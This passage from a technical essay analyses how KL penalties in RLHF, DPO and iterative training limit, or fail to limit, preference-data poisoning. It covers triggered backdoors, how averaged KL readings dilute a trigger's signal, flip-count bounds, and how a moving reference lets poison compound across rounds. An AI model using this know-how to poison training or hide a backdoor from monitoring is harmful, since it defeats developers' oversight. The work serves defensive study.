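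Other developers keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.1 with a frozen reference while training a model to review scientific papers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty for stability over long runs but periodically resets the reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. But the term in those experiments measured distance from the policy that had just generated the training data, so it limited the size of each update rather than the distance from the original model. For its language models, the paper used a coefficient of 0.001, at which Δ = 0.2 gives a factor of e²⁰⁰.

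Label flips can't corrupt a reward that comes from a program checking an answer, so much of this evidence doesn't apply directly to the attack considered here. But *Olmo 3* (2025) combined rewards for mathematics and code with two scores for general quality in its reinforcement learning run, and the policy's divergence from its reference grew gradually throughout. In a run like that, how far the policy diverges depends on when the developers stop training.

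Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that an objective with only a verifiable reward does not limit drift from human language. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning before it can drift arbitrarily far without losing any reward. They measure drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, the reverse of the direction used here. They also prove that any ceiling on this drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach, which helps explain why developers drop the KL penalty. Both theorems concern what the objective permits, and a typical run may drift much less.

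Reinforcement learning seems to stay close to its starting point even apart from the KL penalty. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that do well on a new task, training on the model's own samples tends to find ones near the original in KL divergence. This tendency offers some protection against incidental damage but less against poisoning, because if the false reward favors a bad behavior, the nearest policy that does well on that reward also shows the behavior.

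### How much change a nat can buy

Pinsker's inequality puts a number on the reassurance that a low KL reading offers. For any behavior, the difference between its probability under the trained policy and under the reference is at most

√(KL/2).

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats means that the probability of any behavior can have changed by at most about 7 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points, and from 2 nats upward the inequality rules out no change at all. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats on short continuations, far above that level.

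For rare behaviors, a sharper bound comes from sorting all responses into two groups, those that show the behavior and those that don't. Merging responses into groups can't increase a KL divergence. If the behavior has probability p in the reference and q after training, then

KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Training reaches this minimum if it changes only how often the behavior occurs and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Raising a behavior from 0.1% to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.76 nats, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.5. Raising it to 99% requires at least 6.8. If the measured divergence on a prompt is 2 nats, bad responses therefore can't be a majority there, but one nat is enough to raise the behavior from 0.1% to 22%.

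Such a divergence can be easy to miss in long responses if developers look at the per-token average. If adopting a behavior adds 6.8 nats over a 500-token response, the average is 0.014 nats per token, and most of the divergence may fall on the few tokens that determine whether the response shows the behavior.

### Triggers and averages

A trigger dilutes the reading further. Suppose the poisoned policy shows the behavior 99% of the time when a trigger is present, triggered prompts make up 0.5% of the total, and the policy is unchanged elsewhere. The average divergence over all prompts is

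0.005 × 6.8 = 0.034 nats.

The average would show almost no change, but an attacker who puts the trigger into every prompt gets the behavior nearly every time.

A KL *penalty* isn't diluted this way. The training objective averages each prompt's reward minus β times its divergence. On a triggered prompt, raising the behavior from 0.1% to 99% produces a divergence of 6.8 nats, which subtracts 0.68 from that prompt's term at β = 0.1. If triggered prompts are rare, the penalty and the reward gained shrink by the same factor in the average, so the best policy for those prompts doesn't change. At the exact optimum, the poison would need to give the behavior a reward advantage of about 1.15 for it to reach 99%, however rare the triggered prompts are. Real training won't separate prompts this cleanly, because a network shares its parameters among them, but the penalty still applies to the prompts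 where the behavior changes.

A *budget* on average divergence can fail completely. If 0.5% of prompts contain the trigger, an average of 10 nats leaves room for 2,000 nats on each of them when the other prompts use none. Developers who adjust β to hit a target divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, still penalize every prompt, but they no longer choose the penalty's strength. The adjustment responds to divergence on the other 99.5% of prompts, so if honest training uses few nats there, β falls, which raises the cap on the triggered prompts.

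Monitoring the divergence on individual prompts instead of the average can still miss the poisoning. A random sample of 200 prompts would contain no triggered prompt 37% of the time. With 1,000 prompts that chance is under 1%, but the developer must still recognize a triggered prompt from its divergence. If honest training moves the policy by about 10 nats on ordinary prompts, an extra 6.8 nats on a few prompts may look like normal variation.

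### References that imitate people

The analysis so far measures distance from the reference policy, but developers ultimately care about distance from the behavior of people they trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to a model of people and still be very far from the people themselves, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If trusted people never take some action but their imitator takes it with a small probability, a policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people.

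Cohen and colleagues' main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives simpler ones more weight. In a new situation, the data cannot rule out that people would start behaving in some new, simple way, so the imitator has to give that behavior some probability. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can then adopt the behavior, which adds a limited number of nats to the KL divergence at the start and almost none afterward. They prove that after a simple unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. Apart from a constant, that divergence depends on the length of the shortest programs describing the event, the reward and one further number. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

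A trigger is a new and simple event of this kind. The honest data contain no examples of how people respond to it, so the reference policy's low probability of bad behavior after the trigger is an extrapolation.

Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a student and trained a policy, with Mixtral as its reference, to play the teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They set a hard limit on the KL divergence over a whole conversation because they had struggled to find a fixed penalty that worked. A weak penalty had no effect once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and one strong enough to stop the strategy prevented learning. With a limit of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred in the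 first few turns. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy produced the same silence part of the time.

A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent in this way, so the policy probably diverged more from real teachers than from the reference model that imitates them. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons.

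The experiment used a flawed reward and no poisoned labels, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can compute. Cohen and colleagues also say they did not confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they are nearly optimal, which is one step of the argument. Even with these limits, a low probability in the reference is weaker protection against simple behaviors than the human record would suggest.

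Cohen and colleagues would keep KL divergence, because a limit on total variation distance, the quantity in Pinsker's inequality, would be worse. Under that limit, the policy would raise the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward, even with a perfect reference. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability. They propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the people it imitates, and asks a person for help when the models disagree. With high probability, a policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the people's own behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be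 catastrophic.

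## What one-round theory and experiments show

If the KL penalty limits poisoning, an attacker should need more false labels to reach a policy far from the reference, and still more when β is larger. Theorists have checked both predictions in simplified models where they can calculate the effect of every label. Fewer studies test real language models, and most of those vary β without poisoning any preferences.

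### The cost of reaching a target policy

Nika and colleagues ask how few preference pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset of n̄ pairs for training to end close enough to a target policy π†. The attacker can write any pairs. The policies are log-linear, with parameters θ weighting each response's features, and the feature vectors have length at most 1.

For DPO, they prove that the attacker needs at least

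(λ/ξ) (‖θ† − θ_ref‖ − √ε′)² − n̄

added pairs. Here θ† and θ_ref are the parameters of the target and the reference, ε′ is the squared distance from the target that the attacker will accept, and ξ is a constant of about 0.28. If the tolerance is small, doubling the distance to the target quadruples the first term. Because this is a lower bound, it holds against every attack of this kind, including ones that nobody has tried.

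However, this protection comes from λ, not β. λ is the coefficient of an extra term, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², which Nika and colleagues add to the DPO loss to anchor the parameters. Standard DPO has no such term, and with λ = 0 the bound rules out nothing. β drops out because an attacker who can write any pair can make up for a smaller β by writing pairs whose features differ more.

The bound also subtracts every clean pair, in effect covering the case where all of them already help the attacker, so it weakens as the clean dataset grows. An experiment by Yang and colleagues, described below, uses an anchor equivalent to λ = 160 with 160,000 pairs. With those values, the bound is positive only for targets more than about 17 units from the reference. Raising a behavior from 0.1% to 50% takes a log-odds shift of 6.9 nats, which a move of only 3.5 units can produce if the features separate the behavior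 well. Nika and colleagues consider this distance requirement reasonable because an attacker's target is often very different from the reference, but a rare behavior can become common at distances much too small for the bound to apply.

Their result for KL-regularized RLHF does contain β. For single responses, the number of pairs that is enough for an attack is at most of the order of

β² (KL(π† ‖ π_ref) − ε′)² / (s²G²) + n̄/s⁴,

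where ε′ is now the KL divergence the attacker will accept between the target and the trained policy. The smallest eigenvalue of the clean data's feature covariance, s, is low when the data barely cover some direction. G measures how far the trained policy's average features still are from the target's.

A larger β and a more distant target both raise this number, as expected if KL regularization caps drift. But the number is an upper bound on the pairs needed, so it can't prove that regularization protects against poisoning. Some attack of that size is guaranteed to succeed, and a far smaller one may succeed too. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the first term by 25, but this only weakens the guarantee for attackers.

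Upper and lower bounds are easy to confuse here. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes Nika and colleagues as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset, but that proportional term occurs only in their upper bounds, and their lower bound falls as the dataset grows. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO stays closer to the reference than RLHF does when the target is far away. They base this on a comparison of the lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF, so the conclusion also depends on the anchor λ.

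### What one flip does

An attacker who can only flip labels must use the responses already in the dataset. In log-linear DPO, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two responses' features. The attacker therefore needs at least g/(2β) flips, as described earlier, where g is the length of the clean gradient at the target. If the attacker can leave an error of ε in that gradient, the minimum falls to (g − ε)/(2β), according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

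This count assumes that every flip pushes in the same direction. The paper proves a stricter bound for datasets whose pairs differ in varied ways. Suppose the attacker needs a total push ten times as large as the strongest single flip. The simple bound requires ten flips. If the feature differences of any two pairs are at right angles, the stricter bound requires 100. If they overlap slightly, with a cosine of up to 0.2, it requires 21. An attacker whose pairs all contrast the same two kinds of response probably needs closer to ten flips than 100.

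A small test on real preference data supports this accounting. The researchers chose seven of 50 pairs to flip, computed the total push, and gave their algorithms only that total. The algorithms recovered the same seven flips. Retraining on the flipped data produced a policy about 0.224 from the clean one, measured as a sum of absolute probability differences, and about 0.012 from the target. Because the target came from a seven-flip attack, the test doesn't show how many flips an arbitrary harmful target would need.

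In a neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient, but the size and direction of the shift change during training. The effects of the flips therefore can't be added up in advance, and the minimum count no longer holds as stated.

### Why a smaller β makes poisoning easier

The paper adds that a smaller β weakens each flip, so canceling a fixed gradient may take more flips. This is consistent with the argument for a cap, in which a smaller β lets poisoning move the policy further, because β also determines how strongly the rest of the data counteracts the poisoning.

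Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many times and 75% of the labels favor A. An attacker flips 5% of the labels, which leaves 70%. The push on the gradient is β × 0.05, so it is five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1. The resistance is the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the log-odds move. It is proportional to β², so it is 25 times as large. The displacement is roughly the push divided by the curvature, and therefore scales as 1/β:

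| β | Push from the flips | Curvature | Change in the optimal log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.5 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0019 | 2.5 nats |

The same flips change the odds by a factor of about 1.7 at β = 0.5 and about 12 at β = 0.1.

The minimum-flip bound agrees with this when the target, rather than the gradient, is held fixed. To lower the log-odds of A by 5 nats, the attacker must flip about 10% of the labels at β = 0.1 and 55% at β = 0.5. The larger β requires more flips because the gradient at the target is 26 times as large, while each flip is only five times as strong.

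A similar relation holds for a separate reward model. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the fewest label changes that make a reward model learn a chosen reward. Their main analysis keeps the model's features fixed and lets the attacker continuously adjust the share of labels favoring each response. By the formula for π*, shifting the policy's log-odds away from the honest policy's by a given amount requires changing the reward by β times that amount. For small changes, the shift in label shares is proportional to the reward change, so their lower bound on the number of label changes also grows in proportion to β.

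They also find that a naive attack can flip many more labels than necessary. A reward model with n features depends on only n combinations of the labels, even if the dataset has far more than n pairs. Many different sets of flips therefore produce the same reward, and the attacker can use the smallest. An estimate of robustness based on one observed attack may be much too high, especially when the dataset is large and the reward model has few features.

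The number of labels an attacker must flip on a comparison can't keep rising with β. It is at most the number of labels the comparison has, because once those labels are unanimous, DPO doesn't cap drift at any β. The 1/β rule describes comparisons where some honest labels still oppose the attacker's.

The rule also holds only after enough training. Under plain gradient descent, the attacked and clean runs initially separate faster when β is larger, because the push is larger. In the example with 75% of labels favoring A, a step size of 1 would separate the runs by about 0.2 nats after ten steps at β = 0.5, and by 0.05 at β = 0.1. After a little over a hundred steps, the separation would be larger at β = 0.1. Many optimizers remove this early advantage of a small β, because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradient.

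### Attacked training compared with clean training

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on drift by comparing gradient descent on clean data with gradient descent from the same starting point on data containing up to K flips. If the flips and the defense together change the gradient by at most D, and the loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction that training uses, the two sets of parameters differ by at most D/μ, however long training lasts. The KL divergence between the policies is then at most ½(D/μ)². Because D is proportional to β and μ contains a factor of β², D/μ again scales as 1/β.

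The guarantee assumes that training stays within a radius R of the reference parameters. Far from the reference, the DPO loss flattens, μ approaches zero and the bound disappears. The paper gives an example with no curvature in which the gap between the attacked and clean runs grows with every step.

The size of the ball, R, also affects the 1/β rule. The curvature contains a second factor, which can shrink as βR grows because the loss can move farther from its starting point. With R = 10, that factor is at least 0.105 at β = 0.1 but can fall to 0.00005 at β = 0.5, so the worst-case bound is looser at the larger β. The 1/β rule returns if R shrinks in proportion as β grows, which is plausible since a stronger penalty should keep training closer to the reference. But the paper assumes the ball and doesn't derive it from β, so its guarantee isn't evidence that the penalty keeps the policy close.

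To reduce D, before training the researchers discard the K pairs that could change the gradient most if flipped. They score this possible change as β times the length of the pair's feature difference. Swapping the two responses doesn't change that length, so an attacker can't lower a pair's score by flipping it. The method doesn't try to detect which labels are false, so it also discards honest information. A softer version keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight.

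Experiments on the defense used 160,000 pairs from Reddit discussions with β = 1, and flipped 30% of the labels as a stress test. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the average KL divergence from the clean policy to the attacked one was 0.155 nats with ordinary DPO. Trimming reduced it to 0.018, and its softer version to 0.064. Trimming helped less against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, where adding it to DPO with a quadratic anchor lowered the divergence from 0.130 nats to 0.118. For smaller attacks, the harm from discarding good data or anchoring the parameters sometimes outweighed the benefit.

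These measured divergences are far below the upper bound that the theory guarantees. With the experiment's 384 features and β = 1, μ can be at most 0.0026 if training uses every feature direction. The bound would then allow a divergence of more than 7 nats for a change of only 0.01 in the gradient. The experiment used a simple policy on top of fixed text features and evaluated it on sets of 100 candidate responses, so it provides little evidence about the text a poisoned language model would write.

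### Varying β with poisoned labels

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of β on a full language model in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons. To poison a pair, they added a trigger to the prompt and flipped the label, so that the model would learn to give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. With 4% and 5% of the data poisoned, a lower β made the model more vulnerable, as measured by both GPT-4 ratings of harm and scores from a reward model trained on clean data. They attribute this to a lower β letting the model move further from its reference.

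This matches the predicted direction but doesn't test the size of the effect. A test of the 1/β rule would have to measure the change in the log-odds of harmful answers, because a rating from 1 to 5 levels off once most answers are harmful. The team's optimizer rescales its updates by the size of the gradient, so the weaker gradients at low β would not have slowed training much. The attack also grew stronger with more passes over the data, which suggests that the length of training, as well as β, limited it.

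The trigger made a large difference. Without one, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data even when choosing influential pairs, which had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. The difference is consistent with the shortage of honest labels on triggered prompts.

### PPO and DPO under attack

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough to make a DPO model harmful. Rando and Tramèr had needed to poison at least 4% against PPO. This could suggest that PPO's explicit KL penalty limits the policy's drift better than the one built into the DPO loss.

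But in the 0.5% attack, the attacker used a model trained on clean data to choose the pairs estimated to influence training most. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. The table gives the difference in the clean reward model's scores between answers with and without the trigger, after five passes over the data. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, chosen | 1%, chosen | 4%, random |
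|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Choosing which pairs to poison made the attack several times more efficient on all three models. The headline figure of 0.5% fits Llama best. On Mistral and Gemma, poisoning 0.5% of pairs by choice had roughly half the effect of poisoning 4% at random, and the attacker needed about 1% to match or nearly match the random attack.

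The team also compared PPO and DPO directly, with β = 0.1 for both and 10% of the data poisoned at random, and found them similarly vulnerable. Since β was the same, and the two methods share an optimum under standard assumptions, the gap between 0.5% and 4% is weak evidence about the effect of the KL term. It reflects how the attacker selects pairs and how each method learns from them. Rando and Tramèr found that selecting pairs by the gap in their rewards did not improve the attack on PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes it harder to exploit selected pairs, though they didn't test this. Isolating the penalty's effect would require using the same poisoned pairs in both methods and varying β in each.

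Poisoned pairs are difficult to find beforehand. The published version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), reports that even with 5% of the data poisoned, a standard method that looks for unusual internal representations failed to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Trimming can be done without identifying the poisoned pairs, but it needs a reliable upper limit on the number of flips.

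### A learned preference and a changed answer

A model trained with DPO can learn almost perfectly to favor an attacker's response over the alternative in poisoned pairs, yet not generate such responses often. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the DPO pairs were poisoned. Before training, a Pythia model gave the attacker's response the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and afterward in 98.7%. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. The attack success rate on new prompts increased but remained limited.

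The paper suggests that this happens because DPO trains the relative probability of two responses, not the probability of either one. The loss falls if the attacker's response becomes more likely or if the honest response becomes less likely. A response with a probability of one in a trillion can become more likely than the other and still almost never appear. The log-odds between two recorded responses, which most of the theory bounds, can therefore overstate the change in what users see. They can also miss harmful changes in the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, which may rise when both recorded responses become less likely.

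### Newer tests of the penalty

Recent experiments with β mostly concern other kinds of training, but they help show how strongly the coefficient affects behavior. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 3 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with a KL penalty toward the original model, and measured changes in safety, truthfulness and other behaviors. The table covers 112 combinations of model, task and measure, and counts a measure as shifted when its change fell outside a margin of 5 percentage points in a statistical test.

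| β | Average absolute change | Measures that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

Increasing β tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, reduced the average behavioral change by a little under half, far less than the tenfold reduction a developer might expect from the 1/β rule. That rule doesn't apply directly here, because the models learned from example solutions instead of preferences and the data wasn't poisoned. The penalty also reversed some beneficial changes, since it pulls the model toward its starting point whether or not a change is harmful.

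*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a similar drawback with a flawed reward that accepted some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a strong penalty had made the model less likely to exploit the flaw. Raising β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise produce. A poisoner usually wants behavior worse than the base model's, so the penalty should help more often against poisoning, but it would still reduce what the model learns from honest data.

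A penalty can also focus on the parts of a response that matter most. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on data that include harmful examples. Its KL term was much larger on harmful examples than on ordinary task data, so it constrained learning from the harmful ones more, without needing labels. Giving more weight to the tokens most relevant to safety lowered the attack success rate further than a uniform penalty did. This fits the earlier calculation in which a few tokens decide whether a 500-token response shows a behavior, although here the attacker supplied harmful answers rather than false comparisons.

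Protection during one training run may not last into the next. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) discusses work by Soligo and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. A KL penalty suppressed the wider misbehavior, but a little further training without the penalty brought it out. Later training can also help the defender. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning.

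## What changes when the reference moves

Suppose a developer finishes one round of training from a clean reference, and the cap has limited a harmful behavior to a rise from 0.1% to 0.73%. If this policy becomes the reference for the next round, two premises of the argument fail. The reference is no longer clean, because it shows the behavior seven times as often as the original model did. It is also no longer fixed, so the second round's penalty is zero at 0.73% and applies only to movement beyond that.

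### How the tilts add up

Write π_0 for the original model, π_t for the policy after round t, and r_t for the reward learned in that round. With a moving reference, the exact optimum of round t is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_{t−1}(y|x) exp(r_t(x,y)/β).

The same formula gives π_{t−1} in terms of π_{t−2}, and so on back to the original model. Substituting each into the next leaves

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp((r_1(x,y) + … + r_T(x,y))/β).

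If all T rounds use the same reward r, the exponent is Tr/β, the same as for a single round with coefficient β/T. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence for repeated training on verifiable rewards in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. At β = 0.5, five rounds produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and fifty rounds produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.01. A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rounds.

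Poison accumulates in the same way. Suppose poisoning adds an error with range Δ_t to the reward in round t, and the honest part of each reward is the same as it would have been in a clean run. After T rounds, the poisoned and clean policies can differ in the log-probability of any response by at most

(Δ_1 + … + Δ_T)/β.

Training reaches this limit only if the errors favor the same responses in every round. An attacker who promotes one brand in the first round and its rival in the second causes less total drift.

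With a moving reference, labels keep moving the policy even after it has learned the preference they record, because people compare two responses without regard to how often the policy gives each one. If 75% of the labels favor response A over response B, the reward gap is 1.1, and at β = 0.1 one round of DPO adds 11 nats to the log-odds of A over B. In the next round, labelers who see the same two responses split 75 to 25 again, and training adds another 11 nats on top of the new reference. With a fixed reference, the second round has the same optimum as the first, 11 nats above the original model's log-odds.

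Drift can also accumulate when training doesn't reach the exact optimum. For any sequence of policies, the log-ratio between the last policy and the original is the sum of the log-ratios between neighboring rounds. The KL term penalizes this whole sum when the reference is fixed, but when the reference moves, it penalizes each term separately, and the objective doesn't limit the number of terms.

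### β sets the speed

Researchers in optimization call this procedure *mirror descent*. Each step weighs the gain from moving against the distance from the current point, regardless of how far that point is from the start. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) describes a KL penalty toward the previous policy as mirror descent applied separately to each state, which is each prompt for a language model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the resulting update also has the form of the multiplicative-weights rule, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of its score and then rescales.

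In mirror descent, 1/β acts as the step size. A larger β makes each step smaller, so reaching the best policy takes longer, but it doesn't change which policy is best. With enough rounds, any β leads to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring responses, just as training without a penalty would.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the rate. After t exact rounds, the policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

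β log(C)/t,

where C is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the original model's probability of giving a best response. If the poisoned reward favors a behavior that starts at 0.1%, C is 1,000. At β = 0.1 the shortfall is then at most 0.69/t. If the behavior's reward advantage is 0.2 and all other responses score equally, this guarantees the behavior a majority within seven rounds. (An exact calculation gives four.) Raising β to 0.5 multiplies the guaranteed number of rounds by five.

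Developers who move the reference want this property when rewards are honest, because a strong penalty toward a fixed reference limits improvement. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that weakening the penalty instead can cause a different problem. They analyze REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, on an example in which the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Expected reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value because training initially favors responses that are good but not the best. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. Repeated short moves under a strong penalty avoid this collapse.

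Some practical evidence also favors moving the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a comparison in which a dynamic reference gave better results than a fixed one. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) held the total amount of training data constant and found that more rounds with less data in each gave better performance and more stable training. They updated both the reference and the model that generates the responses, so the gain can't be credited to the reference alone.

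The rate theorem also covers inexact training if each round's policy ends close enough to its exact target. For four rounds and C = 1,000, that means within about 0.0000004 nats, which ordinary training runs are unlikely to achieve. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so runs that miss it may still accumulate tilt as the formula predicts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives a more reassuring account of iterative DPO, in which each round brings the policy closer to one proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward that the preferences imply. The accumulated formula suggests that further training would move the policy past that target. If the original policy is uniform and β = 1, the first round reaches exp(r) exactly and the second reaches exp(2r). After enough rounds, even mild preferences, honest or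 false, become near-certainties.

### Four rounds from 0.1%

In the running example, the behavior starts at 0.1%, the corruption range is 0.2 and β is 0.1, so each round can add at most 2 nats of tilt. The table gives the behavior's probability after each round, assuming that honest labels neither favor nor discourage the behavior and that the attacker achieves the full tilt every round. Its two KL divergence columns, in nats, are for the moving reference.

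| Round | Fixed reference | Moving reference | KL from previous round | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.73% | 5.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 29% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.73% | 75% | 0.45 | 4.61 |

Every round with a moving reference multiplies the odds by 7.4, but the first round adds about 0.6 percentage points to the probability and the fourth adds 46. A developer who tested the model after the first round would have little warning of the large increase in the fourth.

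With a fixed reference, each round's optimum depends only on the original model and that round's reward, so the figure stays at 0.73% however many rounds the developer runs, as long as the corruption range stays at 0.2.

A low starting probability still helps, but now it only delays the behavior. A behavior that begins at one in a million takes seven rounds to pass 50%, compared with four for one that begins at 0.1%. A larger β also delays it, to 18 rounds at β = 0.5. That delay may protect a developer who plans three rounds, but not one who retrains every week for a year.

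### Why the divergences do not add

The four KL divergences measured between successive rounds sum to 0.81 nats, but the last policy is 4.6 nats from the original. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence from the original can exceed the sum of the steps.

For two rounds, an exact identity shows where the rest comes from:

KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) + Σ_y (π_2(y) − π_1(y)) log(π_1(y)/π_0(y)).

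The last term multiplies the change in probability during the second round by the log-ratio built up in the first. It is positive if the second round continues in the same direction. In the running example, it equals the rise in the behavior's probability times the tilt accumulated before that round. In the fourth round this is 0.46 × 6, or about 2.8 nats. The penalty in that round applies to 0.45 nats, while the policy's divergence from the original model grows by 3.2. Over the second, third and fourth rounds, these extra terms add up to 3.8 nats, which is the whole difference between 0.81 and 4.6.

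For small changes, as Rad and colleagues note, KL divergence is approximately quadratic, like half a squared distance. A step half as long has a quarter of the divergence, so two such steps in the same direction add up to half the divergence of the single long step. Dividing a given movement into T small rounds therefore cuts the total measured KL by roughly a factor of T.

After T rounds with equal corruption, the earlier bound on the divergence between the poisoned and clean policies rises from Δ²/(8β²) to T²Δ²/(8β²). In the example, the bound is 0.5 nats after one round and 8 nats after four. The exact worst case for a total tilt of 8 is 4.9 nats, which the example nearly reaches.

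Two other measures obey a triangle inequality, so limits on each round's change add up to a limit on the total. The first is the largest absolute log-ratio over all responses. If no response's log-probability changes by more than 2 nats in a round, none can change by more than 8 nats in four rounds. The second is total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2) in each round, so developers can use round-to-round KL readings alone to bound the total change in the probability of any behavior by the sum of √(KL/2) over the rounds.

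That bound is valid but soon becomes useless. At 0.01 nats per round, it allows a change of 71 percentage points after ten rounds and more than 100 after 15. In the running example, it passes 100 points after four rounds. A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can at any time learn more by measuring the divergence from it directly.

### What the attacker pays

If one round's cap limits what the attacker can achieve with a given amount of poisoned data, splitting the attack across rounds should reduce the total needed. Nika and colleagues' one-round lower bound for DPO indicates by how much, since it grows with the square of the distance D between the parameters of the target and the reference. They prove an upper bound of the same form for a learner with no clean data, so in that case the amount of poisoned data needed does grow with the squared distance.

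With a moving reference, the attacker can choose T − 1 intermediate targets, spaced evenly on the way to the final one. Each round then covers a distance of D/T and takes a number of pairs proportional to (D/T)², so the total over T rounds is proportional to D²/T. With the earlier anchor of λ = 160 and a target 3.5 units away, reaching the target in one round would take about 7,000 pairs. Reaching it in four rounds would take about 1,750 in total, or fewer than 440 per round.

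This is an inference from a bound on a single round without clean data, and it leaves out much of real training. Honest labels arrive in every round and may pull the policy back. The attacker must keep access throughout and be able to write pairs with the features each round requires. The calculation also needs the same anchor λ in each round, which standard DPO lacks. Even in this idealized setting, the bound is at least two pairs for any round that must move the policy, so the total can't shrink indefinitely as T grows.

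When honest labels provide the resistance, a moving reference helps the attacker in a different way, by reducing the share of labels they must flip in each round. Suppose honest labelers split evenly between A and B, β is 0.1, and the attacker wants to move the log-odds by 6.9 nats. Doing this in one round requires a reward gap of 0.69, which means flipping 16.6% of the labels on that comparison. Over four rounds, each round needs a gap of only 0.17, which means flipping 4.3% of its labels. If every round collects the same number of labels, the total number of flips hardly changes, but the smaller share per round helps an attacker who controls few accounts or fears detection.

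### Only the net signal accumulates

Labels from honest people and attackers enter the same loss, so the balance between them adds up from round to round. The table shows how random flips affect one comparison at β = 0.1 if 75% of honest labels favor A.

| Labels flipped at random | Share favoring A | Tilt toward A per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 11 nats |
| 10% | 70% | 8.5 nats |
| 40% | 55% | 2.0 nats |
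| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels weakens the honest preference but doesn't reverse it. With 40% of the labels flipped, the policy takes about five and a half rounds to move as far toward A as it would in one clean round.

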